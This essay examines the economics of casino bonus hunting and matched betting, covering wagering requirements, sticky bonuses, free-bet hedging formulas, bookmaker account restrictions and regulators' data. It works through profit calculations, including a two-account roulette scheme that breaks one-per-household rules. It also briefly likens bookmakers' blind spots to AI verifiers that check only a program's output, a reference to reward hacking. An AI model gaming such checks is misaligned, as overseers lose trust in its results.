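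The house edge also depends on the player's skill and, in some games, changes over time. To stop skilled bonus hunters at blackjack, an operator has to base the weighting on the lowest edge they can achieve. If that edge is 0.5% and a £100 bonus must be wagered 30 times, a weighting of 15% raises the required turnover to £20,000. The skilled player then loses £100 on average, which cancels out the bonus, while a casual player facing an edge of 2% loses £400. On a progressive slot machine, where part of every stake goes into a growing jackpot, the edge falls as the jackpot rises, so a weighting that was strict enough last month may let hunters profit today.

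### What the conditions cost other customers

The reviewer for Online Casino Tips was not a bonus hunter and said she liked games that made her think. She deposited $30 at Piggs Peak and signed up for $65 in bonuses, which required her to stake $1,500. On slots with a 5% house edge, the expected loss would be $75. She built her balance to $250, but grew bored with small bets, switched to larger ones and lost everything after staking $807.30. She wrote of the casino's generous bonuses, "They never have to worry about actually paying you."

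At Roxy Palace she found that the casino had also given her a $7.50 bonus for her method of payment, which added $287.50 to the turnover she needed. Wagering that extra amount on the same slots would cost her about $14, more than the bonus was worth, so she asked the casino to remove it. She ran out of money there too, well short of the $900. Neither result is surprising, and two sessions by one person are weak evidence of how often customers finished, but they show how a condition meant for bonus hunters can make a bonus unattractive to someone who simply wants to play.

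Both casinos also set harsher terms by nationality. Piggs Peak told Danish players "you're too clever for us!" and doubled their wagering requirement to 30 times the deposit plus the bonus. For a customer who deposited $50 and received $50, the required turnover rose from $1,500 to $3,000. Roxy Palace doubled the requirement on one of its bonuses for Danish and Israeli players. The reviewer linked this to bonus hunters, but the rule also applied to Danes and Israelis who weren't bonus hunters. Operators later became much better at singling out individual customers.

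More promisingly, Roxy Palace also gave easier terms to returning players, who could meet some requirements on games other than slots. The reviewer thought this would weed out hunters without punishing regulars. As with a comp, the casino gave the better reward only after seeing how the customer behaved. A hunter could still pose as a regular, but would first have to bear the cost of the stricter first offer, and the casino offered its special bonus for regulars by invitation only.

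### Sticky bonuses

A sticky bonus seems to solve the original problem, because the customer can bet with it but never withdraw it. The casino deducts it when the customer cashes out. At Golden Palace, a customer with a $50 bonus and a final balance of $70 would receive $20. In exchange, the casino required turnover of only four times the deposit plus the bonus, the lowest requirement one reviewer had ever seen.

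Her conclusion that a sticky bonus "isn't really a bonus at all" because the casino takes no risk is true only for a cautious customer. Someone who deposits £100, receives a £100 sticky bonus, makes small bets and finishes with about £200 gets back about £100. But the casino recovers its £100 only if the customer has money left, so a customer who loses everything has lost the casino's £100 as well as their own.

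The hunter therefore plays until the balance either reaches a high target T or falls to zero. In a fair game, the chance of growing a starting balance of D + B to T is (D + B)/T. A successful hunter withdraws T − B, so the expected profit is

((D + B)/T) × (T − B) − D = B(1 − (D + B)/T).

Suppose a bonus hunter deposits £100, receives a £100 bonus, and plays until the balance reaches £400 or runs out. The hunter succeeds half the time and withdraws £300 after the bonus is deducted, so the bonus is worth £50 on average. With a target of £1,000, the hunter succeeds only one time in five but withdraws £900, and the bonus is worth £80. Its value approaches the full £100 as the target rises, so it is worth most to the customer who takes the largest risks. Golden Palace offered new customers a 200% bonus of up to $200, so a deposit of $100 produced a balance of $300. With a target of $1,000, that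 bonus was worth $140 in a fair game. At a 0.5% house edge, the full $1,200 of required turnover would cost only $6.

The calculation for a sticky bonus is the same as for Johnson's loss rebates. The bonus covers part of a losing customer's losses, and a winning customer benefits only from the larger bets it made possible. In the £100 example, the casino bears half of a £200 loss. With r = 50%, L = £200 and W = £200, the rebate formula r × L × W/(W + L) gives £50, which matches the result for the target of £400.

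Two people working together could remove most of the luck. Each deposits £100, receives a £100 sticky bonus and bets the full £200 on the same roulette spin, one on red and the other on black. Unless the ball lands on zero, one account falls to nothing and the other rises to £400, from which its owner withdraws £300. They deposited £200 between them, so they share a profit of £100. Allowing for the chance of a zero, the expected profit is about £92.

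A customer can't withdraw a sticky bonus, so placing opposite bets from one account gains nothing, but splitting them between two accounts produces a nearly certain profit. That may explain why Golden Palace barred games that allow opposite bets even for sticky bonuses. It also limited promotions to one per household and one per shared computer, including those at universities. These limits only work if the operator can detect linked accounts, which later became a large part of its job.

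### Maximum bets

The sticky bonus rewarded large bets, and operators responded by limiting bet size. Big Easy Magazine's *When Could You Be Considered a Bonus Abuser by an Online Casino?* (2022), a promotional article, describes such limits as usual for customers playing with bonus money. It is unclear when they became common. Online Casino Tips' reviews from 2004 and 2005 discuss the promotional terms in detail but do not mention bet limits.

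A maximum bet reduces the bonus's expected value, because a customer making small bets needs far more of them to reach the target and pays the house edge on each one. Big Easy Magazine says the limit protects casinos from many customers each placing one large bet and winning millions between them, but such luck largely averages out for a casino with thousands of customers.

In an even-money game with a house edge of 0.5%, a hunter with the £100 sticky bonus who bets £100 at a time towards a target of £1,000 can expect to make about £73, not much less than the £80 for a fair game. If the casino limits bets to £10, the same plan is worth only about £16, and lowering the target to £480 raises that to only about £37. With a £1 limit, no target is profitable. The wagering requirement hardly affects these results. Smaller bets reduce the hunter's expected profit because they require staking more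 money in total, which increases the expected loss to the house edge.

A bonus that customers can cash needs the same protection. The formula B(1 − kh) assumes that they complete the entire requirement, but someone who goes broke early stops betting and so stops paying the house edge. For a customer who stops as soon as the requirement is met, the bonus is really worth

B − (h × average amount actually staked).

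This can be much more than the simple formula suggests. The £100 slots bonus at 30 times was worth −£50 to somebody who completed it. Suppose instead that the customer puts the whole £200 balance on a single long shot with a 9.5% chance of returning £2,000, which is still a 5% edge. They usually lose and have nothing left to stake. If they win, they complete the other £2,800 of turnover in small bets, which costs £140 and leaves £1,860. The expected profit is

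(0.095 × £1,860) − £100 = £76.70.

So a weighting that satisfies kh/w ≥ 1 does not protect the casino from a customer who can bet without limit. With a low maximum bet, most customers stake much more of the required amount before going broke, so the simple formula is a better guide. But a low limit doesn't guarantee this if the casino has slot machines that pay rare, very large prizes on small stakes.

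A maximum bet has little effect on customers who would have made small bets anyway, whereas a higher wagering requirement makes the bonus worse for everybody. Some operators later added vague clauses against "irregular play", which are harder for customers to follow than a stated limit.

### Withdrawal caps

Operators can also limit the total a customer may withdraw from a bonus. As with maximum bets, it is hard to say when this began. Golden Palace's 2004 limit of $4,000 a week only delayed larger withdrawals, because customers received the rest in later weeks.

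Suppose the casino caps withdrawals from the £100 sticky bonus at £200. The hunter gains nothing from a balance above £300, since the casino deducts the £100 bonus and pays at most £200 of what remains. In a fair game, the balance grows from £200 to £300 two times out of three, so the offer is worth

(2/3 × £200) − £100 = about £33.

A target of £1,000, formerly worth £80, now produces an average loss of £60, because the hunter reaches it one time in five and still receives only £200. The cap has removed the reward for taking larger and larger risks. In general, with a cap of C, the best target is B + C and the bonus is worth

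B × (C − D)/(B + C).

If the cap is no larger than the deposit, the value falls to zero or below, and the house edge can only reduce it further. The cap works without a list of games or an estimate of anyone's skill. Its cost falls on lucky customers, including those who were not trying to exploit anything. Someone who plays slots for fun and turns the bonus into £1,000 has to give up the £100 bonus and another £700.

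Operators have also offered bonuses that keep the customer's own money separate from the bonus money. An undated guide from OddsMonkey, which sells tools to people who profit from promotions, describes a "second chance" approach to these bonuses. The customer plays with their own cash and stops if they reach a target profit. Only bets made with bonus money count towards the wagering requirement, so a customer who wins early can take the cash instead of playing on to earn the bonus.

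Suppose the customer deposits £100 and aims for £500 in a fair game. One time in five they succeed, withdraw the money and give up the bonus. The other four times they lose their deposit and move on to the bonus. If playing through the bonus is worth £40 on average, the offer is worth four-fifths of that, or £32. A higher target would make them more likely to reach the bonus, so the offer would be worth slightly more. Like Johnson, the customer collects money from the casino only after a loss. OddsMonkey provides a simulator for working out when to stop.

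## Betting exchanges and matched betting from 2000

Most of the casino bonuses described so far were profitable only on average, so a hunter needed many offers, or an accomplice, to even out luck. Betting exchanges, where customers bet with each other instead of with a bookmaker, made bookmakers' promotions much safer to collect. In 2000, Andrew Black and Edward Wray founded Betfair, which became the largest exchange.

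The promotion is usually a free bet, a token that pays the winnings of a bet but not the stake. To get one, a new customer places a qualifying bet with their own money. A customer who places only these two bets may well lose both, but a matched bettor offsets each with an opposite bet on an exchange and so keeps most of the token's value.

### Betting against an outcome

A bookmaker's customers can only back an outcome, which means betting that it will happen. Somebody who thinks Arsenal won't beat Leicester has to back both a Leicester win and a draw, and pays the bookmaker's margin on each. The patent application *Betting Exchange System* (2001) put the typical British margin, or overround, at 10–15%. At that rate, a customer who covered every result would pay £1.10 to £1.15 for each pound they were sure to get back.

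An exchange also lets customers lay an outcome, which means accepting somebody else's bet on it. In the application's example, Alex backs Arsenal for £100 at odds of 5 to 4 and Belinda lays the same bet. If Arsenal win, Belinda pays Alex £125. If they lose or draw, she wins Alex's £100. The £125 is her liability, and the exchange refuses the bet unless her account can cover it.

Exchanges quote decimal odds, which give the total return on a £1 stake, including the stake, so 5 to 4 becomes 2.25. A customer who lays a stake S at decimal odds L therefore risks S(L − 1). Sporting Life gives the example of laying the racing driver Lando Norris to win the British Grand Prix, with a £10 stake at odds of 6.6. The layer gains £10 if Norris fails to win and loses £56 if he wins. The exchange takes a commission on winnings only. *BBE* (2021), which describes a simulated exchange, gives 5% as an example.

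Customers could exploit free bets without an exchange, but less profitably. Nakharutai, Caiado and Troffaes (2019), in *Evaluating betting odds and free coupons using desirability*, collected 27 bookmakers' odds on the winner of football's Euro 2016. Even at the best odds for each of the 24 teams, covering them all cost about £1.03 for every pound returned. They then added a free bet from one bookmaker, equal to the customer's first bet and valid only on a different team. Of the 552 ways to choose the two teams, four gave a sure profit if the customer covered the other teams at the same bookmaker. The best was worth about 21p for each pound of free bet. In their example of a single match, which has only three possible results, a £5 free bet produced a sure £2.24, or 45p in the pound. With an exchange, the figure can exceed 70p.

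### One offer worked through

Suppose a bookmaker gives a £20 free bet to anyone who first stakes £20 of their own money. The calculation needs six quantities:

- B is the qualifying stake, here £20.
- F is the face value of the free bet, also £20.
- O is the bookmaker's decimal odds on the chosen outcome.
- L is the exchange's decimal odds for laying the same outcome.
- c is the exchange's commission, here 2%, or 0.02.
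- S is the stake that the customer lays on the exchange.

The customer makes the qualifying bet on a team at O = 2.0 and lays the same team at L = 2.04. If the team wins, the customer gains B(O − 1) at the bookmaker and loses S(L − 1) on the exchange. If it doesn't, they lose B and gain S(1 − c). The two results are equal when

S = BO/(L − c) = £40/2.02 = £19.80,

and the customer then loses about 59p either way.

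With the free bet, a losing bet costs nothing at the bookmaker, because the customer did not pay for the stake. A winning bet still gains F(O − 1). The right amount to lay is now S = F(O − 1)/(L − c), and the value the customer keeps is

F(O − 1)(1 − c)/(L − c).

If the customer backs at odds of 5.0 and lays at 5.2, the lay stake is £15.44 and the customer keeps about £15.14. The table shows the calculations for both results of both bets.

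| Bet | Result | At the bookmaker | On the exchange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying bet at 2.0 | Team wins | +£20.00 | −£20.59 | −£0.59 |
| Qualifying bet at 2.0 | Team doesn't win | −£20.00 | +£19.41 | −£0.59 |
| Free bet at 5.0 | Team wins | +£80.00 | −£64.86 | +£15.14 |
| Free bet at 5.0 | Team doesn't win | £0.00 | +£15.14 | +£15.14 |

The whole offer is worth £14.54 to the customer, who doesn't need to predict the result of either match. At 5% commission, it would still be worth £13.85.

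Longer odds keep more of the free bet's value but require more money in the exchange account. If the customer uses the £20 free bet at odds of 2.0 and lays it at 2.04, they keep only about £9.70. At 5.0, they keep £15.14 but have to set aside £64.86. Longer odds keep more of the value because the bookmaker does not return the £20 stake on a free bet, and that stake is half of the normal payout at 2.0 but only a fifth of it at 5.0.

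### Changes to the terms

Bookmakers have attached various conditions to these offers, and each one changes how much a matched bettor can earn. Some probably also serve ordinary marketing purposes, so they were not necessarily all aimed at matched bettors. The table below applies the odds and commission from the example to a £20 offer with different terms.

| Terms of the offer | Matched bettor's profit |
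|---|---|
| Free bet, stake returned | £18.81 |
| Free bet, stake not returned | £14.54 |
| The same, but the qualifying bet must combine three matches | £13.41 |
| Free bet only if the first bet loses | £11.19 |
| Casino spins, with winnings to be staked ten times | at least £8.91 on average |
| Free bet only if the match ends 0–0 | £0.55 |

Under a "stake not returned" rule, a winning free bet pays only the winnings. If it also returned the stake, the customer would keep FO(1 − c)/(L − c), which is £19.41 at odds of 2.0. Withholding the stake cuts that to £9.70 for a customer who keeps betting at 2.0. A matched bettor recovers most of the difference by moving to odds of 5.0, while a fan who likes to back favourites bears the full loss.

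Without minimum odds, a customer could qualify by backing a near-certainty at 1.1 and would rarely lose the stake. A minimum of 2.0 makes qualifying much riskier for anyone who doesn't hedge. For a matched bettor, it raises the cost of the qualifying bet from about 22p (at 1.1, laid at 1.11) to 59p. It doesn't affect how they use the free bet, since they want longer odds anyway. These terms are still common. CaughtOffside's *Free Bets UK* (2026) compares the offers available in November 2026 by minimum odds and expiry date.

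An accumulator combines several bets, called legs, and pays only if all of them win. Its odds are the odds of the legs multiplied together. A matched bettor can't normally lay a whole accumulator of their own choosing on an exchange, so they choose matches that don't overlap and lay one leg at a time, continuing only if the previous leg wins. If each leg has odds of 2.0 and is laid at 2.04, each lay preserves about 97% of the stake. Three legs therefore preserve about 91%, and the qualifying bet costs £1.73 instead of the 59p for a single bet.

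If the bookmaker instead requires the free bet to be placed on an accumulator, the matched bettor may even gain. Three legs at 2.0 make combined odds of 8.0, and the customer can keep about £15.99, more than from a single bet at 5.0. But the customer needs up to £124 in the exchange account, has to wait for each match and be available before it starts, and doesn't know the later lay odds in advance.

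Bookmakers also split rewards into several tokens. *Betfred World Cup Offer* (Louis, 2026) describes a promotion that gave new customers £50 in free bets, divided into parts, for a £10 stake. If all £50 had come as ordinary free bets, a matched bettor could have kept about £38 at the odds used above, but would have had to place a separate pair of bets for each part.

**Conditional refunds.** Some offers pay the free bet only after a certain result. If the first bet has to lose, the matched bettor places it at odds of 5.0 and lays slightly less than usual, because a loss now earns the bettor a free bet worth £15.14. A lay stake of £16.38 gives a profit of £11.19 whatever the result.

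A rarer condition reduces the value much more, but only because the bookmaker seldom gives anyone the free bet. Suppose the customer gets it only if the match ends 0–0, and the exchange's odds for laying that score are 13.0. The customer hedges the first bet as before, at a cost of 59p, and also lays the 0–0 score, which turns the chance of a £15.14 token into a certain £1.14. That leaves a profit of 55p, which is hardly worth the time.

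**Casino spins.** Matched bettors can't bet against a slot machine, so free spins are the one kind of reward they can't hedge. They can still hedge the qualifying bet, which limits their loss to 59p. At a house edge of 5%, £20 of spins wins £19 on average. If the customer must stake those winnings ten times, that costs at most half of them, leaving at least £9.50 on average. Over many offers, a bettor's results approach the average, as they did for casino bonus hunters. Britain has since banned promotions that mix gambling products in this way.

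### What the bookmaker can observe

All these conditions depend on the stake, the odds, the match and the result, which are in the bookmaker's own records. The lay bet is in another company's records. If a fan and a matched bettor each stake £20 on the fan's team at 2.0, the bookmaker can't tell their bets apart. If the terms of an offer depend only on that bet, the bookmaker has to pay both customers or neither.

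This limits what better wording can achieve. A bookmaker could forbid hedging in its terms, but it couldn't tell from a single bet whether the customer had obeyed, because any hedging bet would be on an exchange, where the bookmaker couldn't see it. A casino that forbids betting on red and black together can detect violations more easily, because both bets are on its own tables. Likewise, the customers Nakharutai and colleagues studied covered every team at the bookmaker that had given them the free bet, so it could see all their bets. AI developers face a similar limit with verifiers that check only a program's output.

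The bonus terms can change only the size of the payment, and they change it for everybody. Matched bettors adjust their odds and lay stakes to each new condition, but ordinary customers mostly don't, so ordinary customers can lose more from a change than the matched bettors it was aimed at.

A bookmaker learns more from a customer's history than from one bet. A customer who bets only when there is an offer stands out after a few months. Bookmakers have used such evidence about individual customers to restrict accounts rather than to write better offers.

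Flutter owns both the Betfair exchange and the bookmaker Paddy Power, so in principle it could also detect matched betting by comparing a customer's bets at the two. The customer could then use a different exchange, though there are fewer than there were. Goldsmith (2026), in *Matchbook completes acquisition of rival exchange Betdaq*, reported that Matchbook had bought Betdaq that October, combining two of the older exchanges. According to Mullan (2026), in *Matchbook Acquires Betting Exchange Betdaq*, Betdaq's own exchange was to close to trading a week later. Prediction markets, where customers trade on whether something will happen, may make up for some of this. Dawson (2026), in *ADI Predictstreet brings prediction markets to Matchbook in UK, Ireland and Brazil*, describes a partnership that offers them to Matchbook's customers. Such a market could serve as the hedge if it covers the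 same match as a free bet.

### Forums, paid services and the advertising regulator

The algebra above is not difficult, but few people would work it out for themselves to make £15. Most never have to, because subscription services offer calculators that give the lay stake once the user types in the odds, along with step-by-step instructions and round-the-clock support forums. OddsMonkey, whose casino simulator appeared in the previous section, reported passing 500,000 users in 2024. *There is no risk, so long as you follow the rules* (Bush-Evans, England and colleagues, 2026) reports that many people first come across matched betting through subscription services, forums, social media and affiliate websites, which earn money by referring customers.

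The Committee of Advertising Practice, which publishes guidance on Britain's advertising code, lists three rulings against advertisements for matched betting services. In one, from 2019, the regulator objected to an OddsMonkey advertisement that stressed how simple it was to earn "a tax-free second income". In another, from 2020, it objected to a Profit Accumulator advertisement that quoted a customer who had earned nothing during six weeks of isolation and was glad of the money.

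The third ruling, in April 2023, concerned a guide on Save the Student, a money advice website for university students. The guide set out seven steps, beginning with opening accounts at Betfair and the bookmaker William Hill. Its writer lost 23p on a £10 qualifying bet, made £17.73 overall in just under 20 minutes, and wrote that this "beats stacking shelves". According to the guide, readers would keep "up to 95%" of each free bet and could soon be making thousands of pounds.

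The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) upheld two objections to the guide. The first was that under-18s might see it. The website also had articles for people applying to university, students in Scotland often start at 17, and Save the Student could not show that under-18s made up less than a quarter of its audience. The second was that the guide exaggerated likely earnings. Save the Student conceded that readers would usually keep 50% to 80% of a free bet, and changed the guide to say so.

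The formula supports the correction, giving 49% at odds of 2.0 and 76% at 5.0. Even with no commission and identical odds on both sides, the customer keeps only 1 − 1/O of the free bet's value, so keeping 95% requires odds of 20. To collect £19 from a £20 free bet at those odds, the customer would need £361 in the exchange account.

The ASA objected to the impression that matched betting provides a steady income. It did not dispute that the method works, and it accepted that matched betting is not itself gambling. Each sign-up offer can be used only once, so a profit of £17.73 in 20 minutes does not translate into a regular wage of more than £50 an hour. The ASA noted that bookmakers commonly block customers they suspect of matched betting, who must then open an account elsewhere to continue, and that the guide left this out.

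### How matched bettors lose money

Bush-Evans and colleagues, most of them at Bournemouth University, provide the best evidence of how matched betting goes in practice. In February 2025 they surveyed 7,041 British gamblers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and invited those who said they currently did matched betting to a second survey. The final sample of 2,112 people had an average age of 39, and about half were men. Two-thirds made matched bets at least once a week. Participants explained in their own words why they didn't regard matched betting as gambling, and described any difficulties they had met and any ways they had lost money. The researchers sorted the 2,954 answers into themes, using a language model to help classify the answers but not to interpret them.

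Many participants were certain that they could not lose. One, whose words became the paper's title, reasoned that someone who follows the rules runs no risk and so isn't gambling. But 51% of the sample had lost money through matched betting at some point, even though 93% used calculators, subscription services or similar tools. The 51% may include people who came out ahead overall, such as someone who lost £50 while learning and made £500 afterwards.

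Participants mostly blamed their losses on their own mistakes. They had miscalculated stakes, misread the terms of an offer or pressed the wrong button. One had laid £10 when she meant to lay £1. At odds of 5.2, that mistake would add £37.80 to the liability, more than the profit from two £20 free bets. Pressing "back" instead of "lay" is worse, because the two bets then win or lose together. In the qualifying bet above, this would turn a sure loss of 59p into a possible loss of £39.80. The largest loss quoted in the paper is £2,750, which the participant blamed on his own stupidity.

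Customers can also lose money without making a mistake. CAP warns that odds can change between placing one bet and the other. If the lay odds on the free bet rise from 5.2 to 6.0 before the customer places the lay bet, the profit falls by about £2. If the lay odds on the qualifying bet rise from 2.04 to 2.3, its cost goes from 59p to £2.81. The loss can be much larger if the bookmaker cancels its half of the bet, because the lay bet stands. With the free bet at 5.0, the customer would then lose £64.86 if the team won. Some participants reported cancelled bets and others had struggled to withdraw their winnings, but the most common difficulty was restricted accounts.

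The third risk is that matched bettors start gambling. Collecting offers means logging in to betting sites week after week, often with money in the account. One participant had started using his profits "to gamble normally", and another said that being on the website made him more likely to chase losses or to bet extra money of his own. The terms of the offers may add to this risk. Bush-Evans and colleagues cite experiments in which some promotions led people to choose riskier bets at longer odds. A free bet that doesn't return its stake rewards the same choice, which is harmless only if the customer hedges the bet.

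On a standard nine-question test, 14% of the sample scored in the range for problem gambling. Participants who regarded matched betting as gambling scored an average of 4.2 out of 27, against 1.4 for those who didn't. Neither figure shows that matched betting causes harm. The researchers recruited only people who already gambled and surveyed them once, so they couldn't tell whether matched betting or other gambling came first. The sample also leaves out anyone who had given up matched betting after a bad loss. It made up 30% of the gamblers in the first survey, a surprisingly high share for such a complicated technique, so some participants may have been describing looser kinds of betting with promotions, in which losses are to be expected.

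## Restricting customers instead of rewriting offers, 2010s to 2026

When a customer's history suggests they are a bonus hunter, a bookmaker can stop them from using an offer without making the offer less generous. Online bookmakers were doing this widely by the 2010s. Under this approach, the value of an offer depends on the operator's opinion of the customer as well as on the stakes, odds and games used in earlier formulas.

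The mildest measure is to withdraw promotions from a customer while still accepting their bets, though British rules now protect people already part-way through an offer. A harsher measure is stake factoring, in which the operator multiplies its normal maximum stake by a factor chosen for that customer. If other people may bet £500 on a match, a customer with a factor of 0.01 may bet only £5, too little for the £20 qualifying bet in the matched betting example. The operator can also set the factor to zero or close the account.

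Casinos had long asked card counters to leave, except in New Jersey, where the Uston ruling barred casinos from doing so. Online operators write a similar right into their terms. Podesta and Thomas reviewed the terms of 20 operators for the Australian government in *Betting restrictions and online wagering in Australia* and found that all of them reserved the right to restrict or close accounts.

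### When a restriction pays

Restricting the wrong person costs an operator money, so it needs some confidence in its judgement. Suppose a bonus hunter costs the operator £15 a month, about what the matched betting offer was worth, and an ordinary customer brings in £24, like the roulette regular who stakes £900. If q is the probability that a particular account belongs to a hunter, closing it pays when

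q × £15 > (1 − q) × £24,

which means that q must exceed 62%.

Withdrawing promotions requires less certainty than closing an account, because an ordinary customer may carry on betting without them. If one in four would leave, the average cost of a mistake falls from £24 to £6, and the operator gains whenever q is above 29%. It therefore makes sense to withdraw promotions first and close accounts only on stronger evidence. This calculation includes only the operator's money. A customer who loses an account by mistake may be annoyed or feel cheated, but that matters to the operator only if it loses business.

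### How many accounts British bookmakers restrict

The best figures come from Britain's Gambling Commission, which asked some of the largest online bookmakers about every account used to place at least one bet in 2024. *Commercial restrictions by betting operators* (Rhodes, 2025) reports that the bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of these 14,923,840 accounts, or 4.31%.

| Restriction | Share of active accounts | Share of restricted accounts |
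|---|---|---|
| Stake factor | 2.68% | 62.17% |
| Account closed | 2.23% | 51.69% |
| Betting withdrawn without closure, including a factor of zero | 0.83% | 19.15% |
| Barred from some markets, such as horse racing | 0.25% | 5.72% |

At least 14% of restricted accounts had a stake factor and were also closed, and Rhodes infers that bookmakers often cut a customer's stakes before closing the account. Some companies relied almost entirely on stake factors, and several never closed accounts for commercial reasons.

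Most stake factors were severe. The last column below shows what each band would mean at a bookmaker whose other customers may bet £500.

| Stake allowed, as a share of the normal maximum | Share of stake-factored accounts | Maximum bet |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to just under 100% | 6.04% | £450 to just under £500 |
| 50–89% | 7.50% | £250 to £445 |
| 10–49% | 29.43% | £50 to £245 |
| 1–9% | 36.22% | £5 to £45 |
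| Above zero, up to 1% | 22.41% | £5 or less |

These shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some operators counted an account twice, for example when its factor changed during the year. Even so, well over half of stake-factored customers were limited to less than a tenth of the normal maximum bet. That limit might make no difference to someone who bets £2 at a time.

The Commission also asked whether each account had made or lost money over its lifetime. Of all active accounts, 25.42% were in profit and 72.54% had lost money. Among restricted accounts, 46.78% were in profit and 51.29% had lost. Combining these percentages with the totals gives the share of each group that bookmakers restricted:

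- Profitable accounts: (0.4678 × 643,779) / (0.2542 × 14,923,840) = about 7.9%.
- Losing accounts: (0.5129 × 643,779) / (0.7254 × 14,923,840) = about 3.1%.

Bookmakers restricted profitable accounts at about 2.6 times the rate of losing ones, but they left 92% of profitable accounts unrestricted. More than half of the restricted accounts had lost money. These figures are approximate because two operators had trouble supplying the data.

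Bookmakers were not necessarily wrong to restrict those losing accounts. In the matched betting example, about 40% of the time the qualifying bet and the free bet both lose at the bookmaker. The bookmaker's records then show a £20 loss, although the customer has made £14.54 once their exchange winnings are counted. A skilled forecaster can also have a losing year, and many people in profit have just been lucky.

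The data do not separate bonus hunters from other restricted customers, such as good forecasters. They also have no separate category for customers who can still bet normally but no longer receive promotions, even though withdrawing promotions targets bonus hunters most directly. The figures therefore cannot show how much bonus abuse the restrictions prevented. They also count accounts, not people, and one person may have accounts with several bookmakers.

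### Judging the bets instead of the winnings

Three researchers found out how bookmakers treat a customer who bets well without using any promotion. Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, did not try to predict football results themselves. They averaged the odds of up to 32 bookmakers and used the average to estimate each result's probability. They then looked for any bookmaker offering much better odds than the rest, and bet when its odds were higher than

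1 / (1/average odds − 0.05).

If the average odds on a home win are 2.0, the threshold is about 2.22. In the historical data, home wins at those average odds happened about 47% of the time, so a bet at 2.3 would return roughly 7% on average. Bookmakers sometimes offer such odds to balance their books when too many people have backed the other side, or to attract customers, in which case the odds work rather like a promotion.

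| Test | Bets | Profit | Reported return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation using final odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | $98,865 | 3.5% |
| Simulation using odds one to five hours before the match, 2015–2016 | 6,994 | $34,932 | 9.9% |
| Practice bets at odds checked on bookmakers' sites, 2016 | 407 | $1,128.50 | 5.5% |
| Real bets, 2016 | 265 | $957.50 | 8.5% |

The stake in every test was $50. At that stake, the 265 real bets would total $13,250, and the $957.50 profit would be a return of 7.2%, not the reported 8.5%. Bookmakers limiting some stakes to less than $50 could explain the difference, but the paper does not address it. The first simulation is much stronger evidence than the live results. Its profit was more than ten standard deviations above what random bets earned. Random betting would match the combined profit of the practice and real bets about one time in 11.

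A few months after the real betting began, bookmakers started refusing the researchers' bets, inspecting them by hand, or accepting only small amounts. Betway limited one bet to $10.45, and Sportingbet limited another to $1.25. Kaunitz and colleagues gave up the experiment. At odds of about 2.3, the standard deviation over 265 bets of $50 is roughly $930, so their profit could easily have been luck. It was also spread over several bookmakers. The bookmakers therefore probably reacted to the kind of bets the researchers placed rather than to their winnings.

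Data from Massachusetts support this explanation. The state's gambling regulator began looking into betting limits in spring 2024, and that December it asked operators for each affected customer's stake factor and closing line value. Closing line value compares the odds a customer took with the final odds before the event. If the closing odds are fair, a bet placed at 2.2 on a team that closes at 2.0 has an expected profit of 2.2/2.0 − 1, or 10% of the stake. A customer who regularly gets better odds than the closing odds is probably betting well, even during a losing run.

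The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that operators were more likely to lower the limits of customers who consistently beat the closing odds, and more likely to raise the limits of those who didn't. Operators had limited 0.64% of accounts, less than the roughly 1% that betting companies had mentioned, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. About 70% of the limited accounts could bet less than a quarter of the default amount. The British rate is higher partly because it includes closures and leaves out accounts that placed no bets that year.

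The regulator requested the same customers' data again six months later. Most stake factors hadn't changed, even when the customer's closing line value had changed substantially. An operator that wrongly limits someone may therefore take a long time to notice, and a customer who changes how they bet may see no benefit. The regulator considered requiring a manual review of every limited customer twice a year.

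### Offers for chosen customers

The Massachusetts data also showed that customers with raised limits were far more likely to be VIPs, while very few limited customers were. VIP programmes give selected customers a personal host and extra incentives. The operator sends its best offers only to people it wants to keep, instead of making an offer public and then withdrawing it from bonus hunters.

In September 2026 the New York Times reported how DraftKings, a large American operator, had chosen such people for its online casino. According to Tupikova's (2026) summary in *NYT*, a model from 2023 ranked players by how much they would lose per promotion and steered bonuses towards those with the highest scores. A bonus hunter would get a low score on any accurate version of this measure. If a £10 bonus leads one customer to lose another £40 and lets a hunter make £10, the operator has no reason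 to send it to the hunter, whatever the bonus terms allow.

The comp formula also rewards expected losses, but it is based on past play, whereas DraftKings was predicting how people would respond to a bonus. A high predicted loss can mean that someone enjoys gambling and can afford it, or that they can't stop. According to Tupikova, the company also shelved a model of gambling harm.

*I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes how a reporter at ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, tested the company's safeguards by betting like a problem gambler. He lost $1,800 on basketball in one night and received an email the next day welcoming him to a "VIP Showcase". He eventually lost $10,000. One person's experience can't show how often this happens, but it shows how an operator can reward the betting pattern its safeguards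 should catch. *DraftKings AI* (ReadWrite, 2026) reports that Massachusetts is investigating how the company targets promotions and that DraftKings denies wrongdoing. New York has proposed rules that would bar betting companies from using AI to customise bonuses (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*).

### The freedom to refuse a bet

Under British law, Rhodes explains, operators have no duty to serve everyone and may restrict any customer, provided they do not discriminate on protected grounds such as race or sex. Skill at betting is not a protected ground. In the United States, Ifrah Law's *Massachusetts Gaming Commission signals intent to regulate sports wagering limits* similarly calls limits an economic decision and notes that operators disclose them in their rules. Vixio's *Massachusetts Regulators Request Data On Sports-Betting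 Player Limitations* reports that, at a meeting with the Massachusetts regulator in September 2024, operators argued that most of the customers they had limited had behaved in specific ways and knew about their limits.

Disclosure in the rules may not inform many people. Podesta and Thomas found that Australian operators usually put these clauses in long legal documents, behind small, hard-to-find links. Kaunitz and colleagues had a stronger objection, that bookmakers publish odds to everybody but refuse bets from people likely to win. They compared this to bait advertising, in which a shop advertises goods that it doesn't intend to sell on those terms. They wanted governments either to make bookmakers admit the practice publicly or to forbid it.

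Forbidding operators to restrict customers could make betting worse for other people. Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the Massachusetts regulator, discussed an Australian approach that requires racing bookmakers to keep their limits consistent. He warned that operators would react and might worsen the product for recreational bettors, according to the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Meeting Minutes 9.30.25 OPEN* (2025). Atlantic City's casinos had similarly changed the game for everyone when they could no longer exclude card counters.

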